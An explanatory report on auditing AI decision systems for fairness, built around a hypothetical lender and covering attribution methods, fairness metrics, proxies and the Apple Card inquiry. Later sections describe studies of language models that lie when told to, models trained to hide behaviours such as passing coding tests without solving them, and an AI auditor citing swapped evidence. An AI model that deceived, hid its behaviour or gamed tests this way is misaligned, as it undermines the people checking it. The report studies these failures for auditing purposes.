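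The larger difficulty is that "fair" can seldom be stated as a condition on every input. The approval gap depends on who applies, so a proof about next year's gap would need an exact description of future applicants and would hold only if that description were right. The claim that changing an applicant's gender never changes the decision is a condition on every input, but proving it would not rule out proxies for gender, just as the resubmission test did not. "Sound lending" is also hard to state this way, because it depends on who repays, and the network contains no record of that.

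Even a well-formed condition can fail to capture what people meant by it. One group of competition problems uses small networks to classify sentences, including questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence, turned each rewording into a point described by 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing those points. A tool can prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly, but another rewording with the same meaning may fall outside it.

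### What explanation tools calculate

Explanation tools are more common than proofs, and they work on networks of any size. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one input. To plot debt, an auditor sets every applicant's debt to 0, keeps their other details unchanged, runs the network and averages the scores. The auditor repeats this with debt at 0.1, 0.2 and so on, then draws a line through the averages.

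The line can hide effects that cancel out. If more years at an address raise the score for half the applicants and lower it by the same amount for the rest, the line is flat. Taylor and colleagues also list individual conditional expectation, which avoids this problem by drawing a separate line for each record.

Shapley values are the best-known form of feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of responsibility for an output. The calculation starts from the average score of all applicants and adds one applicant's details one at a time, crediting each detail with the resulting change in the expected score. Because the credit depends on the order, the method averages over all possible orders. The shares always add up to the difference between this applicant's score and the average.

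The method also needs a way to fill in details it has not yet revealed. The marginal version takes them from other applicants chosen at random, while the conditional version uses only applicants who match the details already revealed. The two versions can give very different results when inputs are related.

Suppose the lender's data include both the income each applicant declares and the income on their payroll records, and the two are always equal. Model P uses declared income as its score. Model Q averages the two incomes. For an applicant with an income of 0.8, both models give a score of 0.8. The average score across all applicants is 0.5.

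With the marginal version, revealing declared income raises Model P's expected score from 0.5 to 0.8, and revealing payroll income does nothing. In Model Q, revealing declared income raises the expected score only to 0.65, because the missing payroll income still averages 0.5. Revealing payroll income then adds the other 0.15. With the conditional version, revealing either income also reveals the other, so the first one revealed is credited with the full 0.3. Averaged over the two orders, each income gets 0.15 in both models.

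| | Marginal: declared | Marginal: payroll | Conditional: declared | Conditional: payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Model Q | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The conditional version can't tell the two models apart, and in Model P it gives half the credit to an input the model ignores. The marginal version can tell them apart, but only by scoring people whose declared and payroll incomes differ, and the data contain none. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates how such artificial cases can force a model to extrapolate where it has little or no training data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) treats the two versions as answering different questions. The conditional version addresses which inputs carry relevant information, and the marginal version addresses which inputs the model uses. *True to the Model or True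 to the Data?* (2020) favors the marginal version for applicants who want to know why a model made a prediction.

No number of the lender's past applications would show whether it was using P or Q. The difference would appear when a self-employed person declared an income of 0.8 and had no payroll income. Model P would still give 0.8, but Model Q would give 0.4, so with a cut-off of 0.5 a lender using Q would refuse the applicant.

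If payroll income were instead a close proxy for gender, a lender using Model P could report that the proxy had no influence or half of the influence, and both would be correct Shapley values. An audit report that relies on Shapley values therefore has to state which version it used. The two versions agree when inputs are independent, but income, debt and occupation are not independent in any real set of loan applications. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows that when inputs are independent, each share in a simple weighted sum depends only on how far the applicant's value is from the mean.

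### Questions that attributions cannot answer

A refused applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, but a positive attribution for income doesn't show this. When a model has only one input, the Shapley value is the applicant's score minus the average score. Someone who scores 0.7 against an average of 0.5 gets an attribution of 0.2, whether the score is rising or falling with income at that point.

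Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers any method whose shares add up to the difference from the average and which treats inputs separately when the model does. Shapley values meet both conditions, and so does a popular alternative called integrated gradients. The argument runs as follows:

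1. Choose two ways the model might behave near the applicant, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls.
2. For each, keep the model fixed near the applicant and bend it elsewhere, which changes the average score, until income gets whatever attribution is wanted.
3. The result is a rising model and a falling model with the same attribution, so nobody can tell which is which from the attribution alone.

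In the worst case, then, the attribution is no better than a guess. A test based on it that flags every falling model at least 80% of the time must also flag some rising model at least 80% of the time. The theorem applies only to families of models flexible enough to bend in this way, which includes ordinary neural networks but not weighted sums.

Bilodeau and colleagues found that the problem also occurs in practice, not just in the worst case. They trained small networks on five tables of data, including one on credit approvals, and three sets of images. They then used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Methods that measure only the slope near the applicant sometimes did much better on the tables,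 but there was no way to know in advance when they would. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a proof that attributions can fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. An auditor can find out whether income matters by changing it and running the model again. If there is a limit on how steeply the output can change, their formula gives the number of queries needed. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and the auditor wants to know if a 5% change in one input can move the output by more than 1%. Five random queries would detect this 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten inputs that change together, the auditor would need about 20,000 queries.

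Other explanations are simple local rules, such as "the network refuses applicants with debt above 0.7 and less than two years at their address". An outsider can check this rule by finding other applicants who fit the description and seeing whether the network refused them too. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that, when the auditor sees only decisions and explanations, the number of cases needed for such a check grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the population that each rule covers. If 400 of the lender's 10,000 applicants fit the description, the check is easy. Checking a rule that covers 1 person in 100,000 takes roughly 100,000 applicants or more.

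Accurate rules can be extremely narrow when a model has many inputs. In an artificial example, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for some people, any rule of a common type either is wrong in at least a sixth of the cases it covers or covers at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, that is about 1 person in 20,000, so the lender's records would probably contain nobody else to check the rule on. The example is extreme, and they accept that some methods can give checkable rules for tables with few inputs. Their result doesn't cover Shapley values, which have no defined region in which to test them. They conclude that an auditor of explanations for complex models needs more access to the model.

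Once the claims are made specific, these results are mostly compatible with the view of the UK actuaries' working party that such tools turn black boxes into grey ones. The repeated queries that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend are one form of the empirical study that Taylor and colleagues favour. A partial dependence plot can support a statement such as "across our 2025 applicants, setting debt higher lowered the average score". An actuary who has to explain why an insurer's reserves moved between two dates may need no more than that. The impossibility results apply to conclusions about an individual that rest on an attribution alone, such as "she would have got the loan with a higher income" or "the network ignored her postcode".

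The working party's contributors on explainable AI advise using several of these tools together. That is good advice when the tools fail in different ways. It would not make Shapley values and integrated gradients reliable, because Bilodeau and colleagues show that a single model can cause every method covered by their theorem to produce misleading results, as long as the methods all use the same comparison group.

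### What access to activations is worth

An auditor can also skip the explanation and train software to recognise a problem from the activations. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much this helps compared with asking more questions or using more computing power. Their auditor was a probe, a small neural network that learns to carry out the audit. They varied the number of queries, the size of the probe and the level of access. At the lowest level, the probe received only the model's output. Higher levels added the raw score behind the output (for language models, word probabilities), then the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. They ran each combination 64 times on three tasks.

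In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with a wide range of gaps and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate. They scored the probe by its average error.

The next task was to detect false answers. The developer of a small classifier receives a query but returns the model's response to a different query, chosen to flip the decision while still looking plausible. The score for this task is the probability that the probe rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

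The last task applied the same score to lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models were told either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and then judged whether statements were true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

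| Task | Effect of more queries | Effect of a larger probe | Effect of more access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error falls by 4 to 10 points | Error falls by 2 to 10 points | Error falls by 1 to 3 points |
| False answers | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little, beyond the smallest probes | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 |
| Lies | Score rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Score rises by at most 0.035 | First hidden layer adds 0.13, later ones 0.01 or less |

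The fairness result makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain the relevant information and the auditor mainly needs enough of them. Reducing the error by 1 to 3 points would still help a lender with a tolerance of 5, but the benefit was small when a large probe had 100 queries.

With access to the decision alone, the probe detected false answers no better than chance, however many queries it had. The raw score and the last hidden layer each improved detection, and the middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input helped again, perhaps because it retains details of the application that later layers lose. The average detection score of 0.69 is modest, though it includes the weakest probes. The developer in the experiment also supplied genuine activations from the wrong query. Goyal and colleagues expect several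 layers of activations to be harder to fake than a single answer, but they did not test a developer who tried. If the auditor has the weights, rerunning the application through the model is a much better check.

For detecting lies, access to one hidden layer helped more than a large increase in the number of transcripts. A probe given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, while one given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the score was 0.98. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral, the smallest of the four models, but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies were easier to spot from the text.

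The probes scored worse on other kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues tested them on models that denied knowing an answer when a user stated a harmful purpose, chose a wrong answer under similar pressure, or misdescribed themselves. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the wrong answers under pressure, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training data usually made transfer slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too. The probes may have learned to recognise traces of an instruction to deceive, which a model that lies for another reason would not show. An auditor could therefore report a near-perfect detection rate that applies only to the kind of lie used in training.

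### From internal evidence to a correct conclusion

The probe in those experiments was built to detect something specific. An auditor who suspects that something is wrong with a model but doesn't know what has a harder task. To study this task, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of a language model for *AuditBench*. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations, and was trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. In each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

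With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools also worked without access to the model's internals. One of them raised the success rate to 58% by having a helper model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the models easiest to audit, but the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone on models more strongly trained against confessing.

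Sometimes the internal tools found the right clue, but the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A tool that breaks activations into recognisable features pointed to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Another internal tool made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. With that tool, its success rate fell to 22%.

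Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between finding evidence and using it may narrow as agents improve. They also warn that behaviours added through narrow training may be easier to find inside a model than ones that develop more gradually. If so, the results would overstate how well the internal tools work on real problems.

Internal evidence can also make an audit report look better supported than it is. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write audit reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. It wrote some reports using notes on the passage and others using evidence from inside another language model that had processed the passage, such as labels for the features that became active. In another version, Yoo secretly swapped in the internal evidence from a different passage. Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to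 5 for correctness and misuse of evidence.

The auditor cited the wrong evidence almost as often as the right evidence, with 9.7 citations per report compared with 10.1. Of the 60 reports with swapped evidence, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. The auditor had mostly understood the passage by reading it, then supported its conclusions with material about something else. Only 3 of those 39 reports included a warning that the evidence was weak. Replacing the ordinary notes with even the right internal evidence lowered the average score for grounding in the passage from 4.52 to 3.25. Adding the right evidence to the notes made the reports slightly more useful but still increased misuse.

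Yoo tested one small AI auditor, so the results don't show that a human practitioner would make the same mistake. But ISAE 3000 requires evidence to be appropriate as well as sufficient, and a reader who checks only whether a report's conclusion sounds right would not notice this failure. An accountancy firm could test its own teams the same way, by giving some of them activations from an unrelated model and seeing whether anyone objects.

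## Why is it hard to say whether a neural network is fair?

Much of the difficulty would remain if the lender went back to its points scorecard, because the common measures of fairness conflict with one another however the decisions are made, and lenders often lack the data to calculate them. Neural networks make fairness harder still to judge, mainly because they are flexible enough to treat people differently in ways that a simple average doesn't show.

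### Measures that conflict

Suppose the lender uses a model to predict who will default, and refuses everyone the model flags. People who call such a model fair may mean any of the following:

- Equal approval rates: the lender approves the same share of men and women. This is demographic parity, the measure in the lender's claim.
- Equal error rates: among people who would have repaid, the lender wrongly refuses the same share of men and women (the false positive rate). Among people who would default, it wrongly approves the same share of each (the miss rate).
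- Equal precision: among the people the lender refuses, the same share of men and women would have defaulted.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women would default on a loan. These default rates are far too high for a normal lender, but they keep the numbers round. Suppose also that the model's precision is 80% and its miss rate is 20% for both groups.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
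| Refused, would have defaulted | 400 | 160 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Refusal rate | 50% | 20% |

The lender refuses 20% of the men who would have repaid but only 5% of such women, and its approval rates are 30 points apart. Nobody chose those gaps. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that they follow from the other figures:

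false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that would default. The precision and miss rate contribute a factor of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for both groups. The base rate contributes a factor of 1 for men and 0.25 for women, so the false positive rates have to be 20% for men and 5% for women.

The lender can close one gap only by opening another. To cut the men's false positive rate to 5% at the same precision, it could refuse only 100 of the 500 men who would default. If it refused 500 women to match the men's refusal rate, at least 300 of those women would have repaid.

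Chouldechova used the formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS, the commercial tool whose reoffending records appeared earlier. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The tool's developer replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

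*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for models that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. Its first condition is that scores are accurate within each group, so that among people who score 0.3, 30% of the men and 30% of the women default. The other two are that people who will default have the same average score in both groups, and that people who will repay do too. A model can meet all three conditions only if it predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly or the two groups default at the same rate. It can come close to meeting them only if one of those is close to true. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to a neural network, a scorecard and a loan officer's judgement.

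The measures conflict less when the base rates are closer together. With default rates of 10% and 8%, and the same precision and miss rate as before, the false positive rates are 2.2% and 1.7% and the refusal rates are 10% and 8%. A lender with a tolerance of 5 percentage points between groups would pass on every measure. An auditor should therefore check the base rates before treating the conflict as serious.

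When the base rates differ widely, somebody has to decide which measure matters most. A woman who is refused a loan she would have repaid has reason to care about the false positive rate. Someone who thinks that past unfairness explains the difference in default rates may want equal approval rates anyway. More loan records would make each figure more exact, but they wouldn't settle which concern should take priority. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. She thinks equal selection rates can suit hiring and university admissions but finds them hard to justify for predicting crime. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation. A practitioner can check that the lender stated suitable criteria and applied them, but shouldn't present the choice of measure as an audit finding.

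### Missing outcomes and missing gender

In practice the lender couldn't fill in most of that table. Without repayment records for the people it refused, it couldn't calculate the precision, the miss rate or the false positive rate. It could calculate the refusal rates, and it could see that 20% of the men it approved (100 of 500) and 5% of the women it approved (40 of 800) defaulted.

Those default rates can differ without any favouritism, so they don't show that the lender went easy on men. As Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, a lender could estimate every applicant's risk perfectly, refuse everyone with a risk above 10%, and still see more defaults in one group. This would happen if a larger share of that group's approved borrowers were just below the limit.

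Coots and colleagues compared profits instead. If interest rates match risk, loans to men and women should earn about the same. They examined 79,251 personal loans from 2019 on a US online lending platform and found that loans to women earned 9.1% a year, compared with 8.3% for men. Women had apparently paid more than their risk justified. The platform's aim of earning higher returns on riskier loans cannot explain the difference, because men were the riskier group. The comparison covers only people who got loans, so it can't show whether the platform wrongly refused women.

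The platform also had no record of its customers' gender or race, because US law forbids lenders from collecting this information for loans other than mortgages. It estimated gender from first names, and race from surnames and addresses. Errors in such estimates usually shrink the measured gap, because each estimated group includes some members of the other.

Suppose the lender inferred sex from first names, using a rule that was right for 94.2% of both men and women, like the French rule mentioned earlier. It would count 348 of its 6,000 men as women and 232 of its 4,000 women as men. A true approval gap of 5.5 points would appear to be about 4.8, and the lender would seem to meet its claim. An auditor who knows the error rate can correct for this, provided the errors are unrelated to the lending decisions. If the rule is least accurate on foreign names, and the lender refuses more people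 with those names, the estimated gap could be too large or too small. Coots and colleagues cite research suggesting that estimates of this kind can substantially understate racial disparities.

### What remains after the lender deletes gender

A lender that deletes gender from its data may still be using proxies for it. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) studied 30,000 credit records from Taiwan and trained models to predict gender from the remaining fields. The best model scored 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of the two genders. Age, marital status, credit limit and the latest bill were among the most useful fields.

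Navya and colleagues found that their credit models nevertheless passed the standard fairness measures, and they take this as proof that those measures miss hidden bias, but their results don't prove it. A score of 0.65 is a weak signal, and it doesn't show that a credit model used the signal to anyone's disadvantage. The credit models were also only 76% to 78% accurate, while predicting that nobody would default would have been about 75% accurate. The study does show that deleting gender leaves information about it behind.

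Those models were logistic regressions and decision trees. A neural network can also work out gender from inputs that reveal nothing individually. Suppose the lender records whether applicants get weekly pay and whether they hold a joint account. Half the men and half the women get weekly pay, and half of each hold a joint account, so neither fact helps anyone guess gender. But 80% of the men have exactly one of the two, while 80% of the women have both or neither. Two hidden units are enough to exploit this:

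1. Unit A takes weekly pay (1 or 0) and subtracts joint account (1 or 0). It passes on 1 for people who have only weekly pay and 0 for everyone else.
2. Unit B does the subtraction the other way round, so it passes on 1 for people who have only a joint account.
3. The output step adds A and B. The total is 1 for 80% of the men and 20% of the women.

A scorecard that awards points for each fact separately cannot single out the people for whom exactly one of those facts is true. An auditor who checked each input for a link with gender would not find the problem either.

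Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply with the same range of finances. In each group, the network approves 500 and refuses 400 because of their finances, and uses the total of A and B to decide the other 100. It approves 80 of those men and 20 of those women, so the overall approval rates are 58% and 52%. This 6-point gap contradicts the lender's claim, yet the network passes the resubmission test described earlier because it has no gender input to change.

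A better version of this test would also change anything else that would have been different if a female applicant had been a man, such as her occupation or her bank account. But nobody knows what those facts would have been for a particular woman. Comparing approval rates is much easier and reveals the gap at once, but it doesn't show whether the gap is justified, since people with exactly one of the two characteristics might default less often.

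Coots and colleagues found a similar problem in real loans from a lending platform. They note that an audit that adjusts for every input in the platform's model would correctly find no effect of gender, because the model doesn't use gender. The platform withheld its risk scores, so they built their own model from the same inputs, without race or gender. Their model overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated Black borrowers' risk.

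Adding race and gender removed both errors. It would also have raised the approval rate by 1.5 points for women and lowered it by 3 points for Black borrowers. But the model's overall ability to rank borrowers barely improved, from 0.665 to 0.667 on the same scale as before. US lending law forbids such a model, so a lender has to find a permitted input that removes the errors or accept them.

Coots and colleagues also used decision trees, so a model can have this problem without any hidden layers. Evidence on whether more flexible models widen the gaps is mixed. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) cites one study in which machine learning increased interest-rate gaps between racial groups. It cites another that found strong racial discrimination in car loans, where staff deal with customers in person, but none in credit cards, where most decisions are automated.

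### Groups within groups

A model can approve men and women at the same rate, and every racial group at the same rate, while approving particular combinations of race and gender at very different rates. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a model that approves only Black men and white women. If all four combinations of race and gender are equally common, it approves half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black applicants and half of the white applicants. An audit that compared approval rates by race and by gender separately would find no disparity, even though the model refuses every Black woman and every white man.

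As in the weekly pay example, the model picks people who have exactly one of two characteristics. A small network can produce this pattern, but a scorecard with separate points for race and gender cannot. Milder versions are common in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports that standard methods for making models fairer often succeed on single traits but leave large gaps for combinations of traits.

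Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, so the lender's 10,000 applicants average only about ten per combination. The margin of error on an approval rate from ten people is about 30 points. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses "resolution limit" to mean the point at which sampling error exceeds the gap under investigation. Even if the network treated every combination alike, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 50 of them.

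The paper proposes counting only the part of a gap that sampling error cannot explain. If a group's approval rate is 35 points below everyone else's and the margin of error is 30 points, the group scores 5. If the gap is 25 points, the group scores zero. This stops developers from trying to fix gaps that are only noise, but a score of zero doesn't mean the group is treated fairly, because the network could really be 25 points less likely to approve its members and the lender would have no way of telling.

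Kearns and colleagues introduced a measure that multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of all applicants. This keeps tiny groups from dominating the results, but it can also make a large gap in a tiny group look negligible. The lender approved 63.4% of its applicants overall. If it refused all ten people in one combination, that group's gap would be 63.4 points, but its score would be about 0.06 points.

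Listing every group becomes impractical when there are many traits, or when a group can be defined by any weighted combination of them. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated group is then equivalent to a learning problem that is hard in the worst case. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) shows that the problem stays hard even when the traits follow independent bell curves and each group consists of the people for whom a weighted sum of the traits is above zero. If a mathematical problem called Learning With Errors has no fast solution, then as the number of traits grows, no fast method can reliably find a group treated even roughly as badly as the worst-treated one.

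Auditors can often do better than the worst case. Kearns and colleagues successfully used simple regression methods to search for badly treated groups in a set of US community and crime records with 18 protected attributes. A search like this can prove that a model is unfair by the chosen measure, because anyone can check the group it finds. If it finds no such group, the auditor still can't tell whether one exists.

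### Equal accuracy, different decisions

If the lender trains its network twice on the same data, it will get two different networks, because training starts from random weights. They may be equally accurate but disagree about individual applicants, which researchers call model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) gives an example of two models that are each correct for 80% of people but make mistakes on different people, so the gaps between groups differ too.

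*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical diagnosis, reports that independently trained models disagree with each other about as often as they are wrong. If the lender's network is wrong about 10% of its 10,000 applicants, retraining could change around 1,000 decisions. Suppose 400 of these involve women, 230 of whom lose an approval and 170 of whom gain one, and the changes among men cancel out. The women's approval rate would fall from 61% to 59.5%, and the gap would grow from 4 points to 5.5. The lender would break its promise even if the new network were as accurate as the old one.

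*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. The researchers studied a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to predict reoffending, and built alternatives to it from records of about 17,500 releases. Models with similar accuracy agreed far more often than in the theoretical worst case. But these models were scorecards with whole-number points, and the researchers had fixed in advance which facts could raise the risk and which could lower it, so the models had much less room to vary than a network with 15,100 weights.

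Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the similar models assigns. The lender could likewise approve anyone whom at least one of its equally accurate networks would approve, although it would probably have more defaults. A less drastic option is to send cases to a person when several networks disagree. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) found that choosing such cases with a single model gives much less stable results than using even a small group of models.

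*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* argues that, because of multiplicity, a company can almost certainly, with some effort, find a model as accurate as its current one but less discriminatory. The lender therefore can't justify a gap as necessary for accuracy until it has looked for alternatives. A lender that trains twenty networks and presents the one with the smallest gap on the test data may have picked one whose gap was small by chance, so an auditor should ask how the lender searched and measure the gap again on new applications.

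### Language models and cheaper audits

The lender could also give a general-purpose language model each application as text and ask whether the applicant will repay. Rewording the question changes the input for every applicant, which can change the approval gap. A fairness result therefore applies to a particular model with a particular prompt and cut-off.

A badly chosen cut-off can make the result of a fairness test meaningless. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, asked a small open model to pick out employed people from Californian census records. With a cut-off of 0.5, it picked fewer than 1 in 1,000 people, although about 45% had jobs. Such a model will pass almost any test that limits the difference in selection rates, because it selects almost nobody.

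Zhang and Chu mainly tested whether the hardware and number formats that run a model could affect an audit. They kept the model, records, prompt and cut-off the same. For a larger model, switching from high-precision arithmetic to a set-up that companies use to save computing power raised the share of people selected from 45% to 54%. The gap between men and women fell from 5.67 points to 4.17, so the model, which had failed a 5-point limit, now passed. Sampling error could explain which side of the limit the model was on, so it hadn't clearly become fairer. When they adjusted the cut-off so that the model selected as many people as before, it failed again.

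Smaller changes in rounding mattered much less, altering 41 of the small model's 204,204 decisions on one graphics chip and 39 on another. But only 38% of the people whose result changed on either chip saw it change on both. Zhang and Chu recommend that auditors declare the acceptable configurations before testing and report the range of verdicts across them. Doing the same with prompts would make it harder for a lender to supply the one wording that happens to pass.

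Testing many prompts and configurations takes many queries, so a cheaper method would help. *Audit Me If You Can*, from January 2026, estimates how much better a model ranks people in one group than in another, using the same 0.5-to-1 scale as the gender-guessing study. The audit works as follows:

1. The auditor queries the model on a small set of cases from both groups.
2. The auditor trains two small language models to imitate the answers. One also makes the gap between the groups as large as it can, and the other makes it as small as it can.
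3. The gaps in the two imitations give a range of plausible values for the real one. The auditor next queries the cases on which the imitations disagree most, then repeats the process until the range is narrow enough.

The researchers compared this with random sampling balanced across the groups. They counted how many queries each method needed to bring its average error over 20 runs below a target.

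| Model under audit | Target error | New method | Balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment filter with deliberate bias | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Comment filter with deliberate bias | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, judging occupations | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, judging occupations | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The savings are largest when the auditor needs a precise answer. The range missed the true gap more often with GPT-4.1 mini, because the imitations were much smaller models with a different design. The researchers warn against treating the range as a guarantee in such cases.

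The method would not help much with the lender's claim. It requires the correct answer for every case, and the lender doesn't know which refused applicants would have repaid. It also measures the wrong thing, because the result would not change if a model lowered every woman's score by the same amount. The lender would approve fewer women, but the model would rank women against each other exactly as well as before.

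The October 2026 method of Biswas and colleagues does measure the gap in selection rates. Its auditors each make 300 queries per round for up to 150 rounds and pool their counts, giving less weight to reports that don't fit the same auditor's previous ones. If the mix of groups or the rate of positive answers in a report is S standard deviations from what that auditor's earlier reports suggest, the report gets a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + S)², with S capped at 8. A report that is 3 standard deviations out counts for one-sixteenth as much as one that matches the earlier reports exactly.

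Biswas and colleagues tested this on a language model that predicted people's occupations from short biographies. Between 1 and 19 dishonest auditors joined 20 honest ones and tried to bring the measured gender gap below 5 points. They succeeded in 97% of runs without the defence and 3% with it. Average error fell from 15.8 points to 3.4, the 78% cut mentioned earlier.

All the remaining failures came from the test with the smallest true gap, 6.3 points, where the model wrongly passed in 9% of runs. That test is also the most like the lender's case, because the lender's gap of 4 points is close to the limit too. Every model in the experiments exceeded the limit, so the results don't show how often the method would fail a model that met it. The defence also relies on dishonest auditors changing their reports over time. An auditor who sent the same false figures every time would look less suspicious,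 but could not adjust them to cancel out the honest reports.

### What a narrow claim can establish

An accountant could reply that nobody has to certify fairness in general, and that most of these problems don't affect the lender's specific claim about approval rates in 2025. The claim specifies the measure, which doesn't depend on who would have repaid. If the network used proxies for gender, their effect is already in the approval rates. The claim covers only past decisions, so it doesn't matter that a retrained network might decide differently. With complete records and reliable data on gender, a practitioner can therefore give reasonable assurance by counting approvals.

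This reply is right for such claims, including those about a few large groups that the lender names in advance, such as women under 30. It is weaker if the lender has to infer gender from names. A measured gap of 4.5 points would then be too close to the limit, because under the first-name rule described above it would correspond to a true gap of about 5.1.

A lender can't test a claim of equal error rates with ordinary lending records, however narrowly it words the claim, because the records don't show whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could find out by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but it would have to accept the losses. A claim that the network treats every combination of ten traits alike is also specific, but ten applicants per combination are too few to test it.

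*Audit Me If You Can* describes its results as a kind of certificate that applies only to the chosen measure, data and moment. It warns that companies may audit only the measures on which they do well. A regulator can limit that choice by prescribing the figures, as New York City does for automated hiring tools, but a prescribed figure can still miss the harm. In the loans that Coots and colleagues studied, women's disadvantage was in the interest rates. A lender could overcharge women in the same way and still truthfully report approval rates for men and women within 5 percentage points of each other.

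## What have audits of real decision systems established?

Investigators have closely examined several systems that made decisions about large numbers of people. Some were opaque, while others were simple enough to work through by hand. The investigators' access ranged from public websites to the power to compel witnesses.

### A regulator's inquiry into Apple Card

The closest real counterpart to the lender's claim is a dispute about Apple Card, which Apple and Goldman Sachs launched in August 2019. Goldman Sachs made the credit decisions. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He blamed sex discrimination by an algorithm that customer service staff couldn't explain. A co-founder of Apple soon reported that he had also received far better terms than his wife.

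The New York State Department of Financial Services published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It reviewed several thousand pages of records and written answers from the two companies, and interviewed witnesses and people who had complained. It also obtained the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch to the first complaints.

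The criteria came from fair lending law. A lender may not use sex in its decisions (disparate treatment), and a policy that never mentions sex can still be unlawful if it produces unequal results (disparate impact). But lenders may offer different terms to people whose creditworthiness differs.

The investigators looked for disparate treatment and found no policy or other evidence that the bank judged women by a different standard. They also asked the bank to explain its decision about each person who had complained to them. The bank cited factors such as credit score, debt, income and missed payments, and its decisions appeared to follow its credit policy.

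To look for disparate impact, the auditors used regression to estimate the difference between men's and women's outcomes after adjusting for other factors. Men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the auditors found no violation.

That finding differs from equal approval rates. Suppose 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women have a long credit history, and a bank approves 90% of people with a long history and 50% of everyone else. It approves 74% of the men and 66% of the women. A regression that adjusts for credit history shows no difference, because men and women with the same history have the same chance of approval. With those approval rates, the lender in the running example would break its 5-point promise but could still pass a test like the regulator's.

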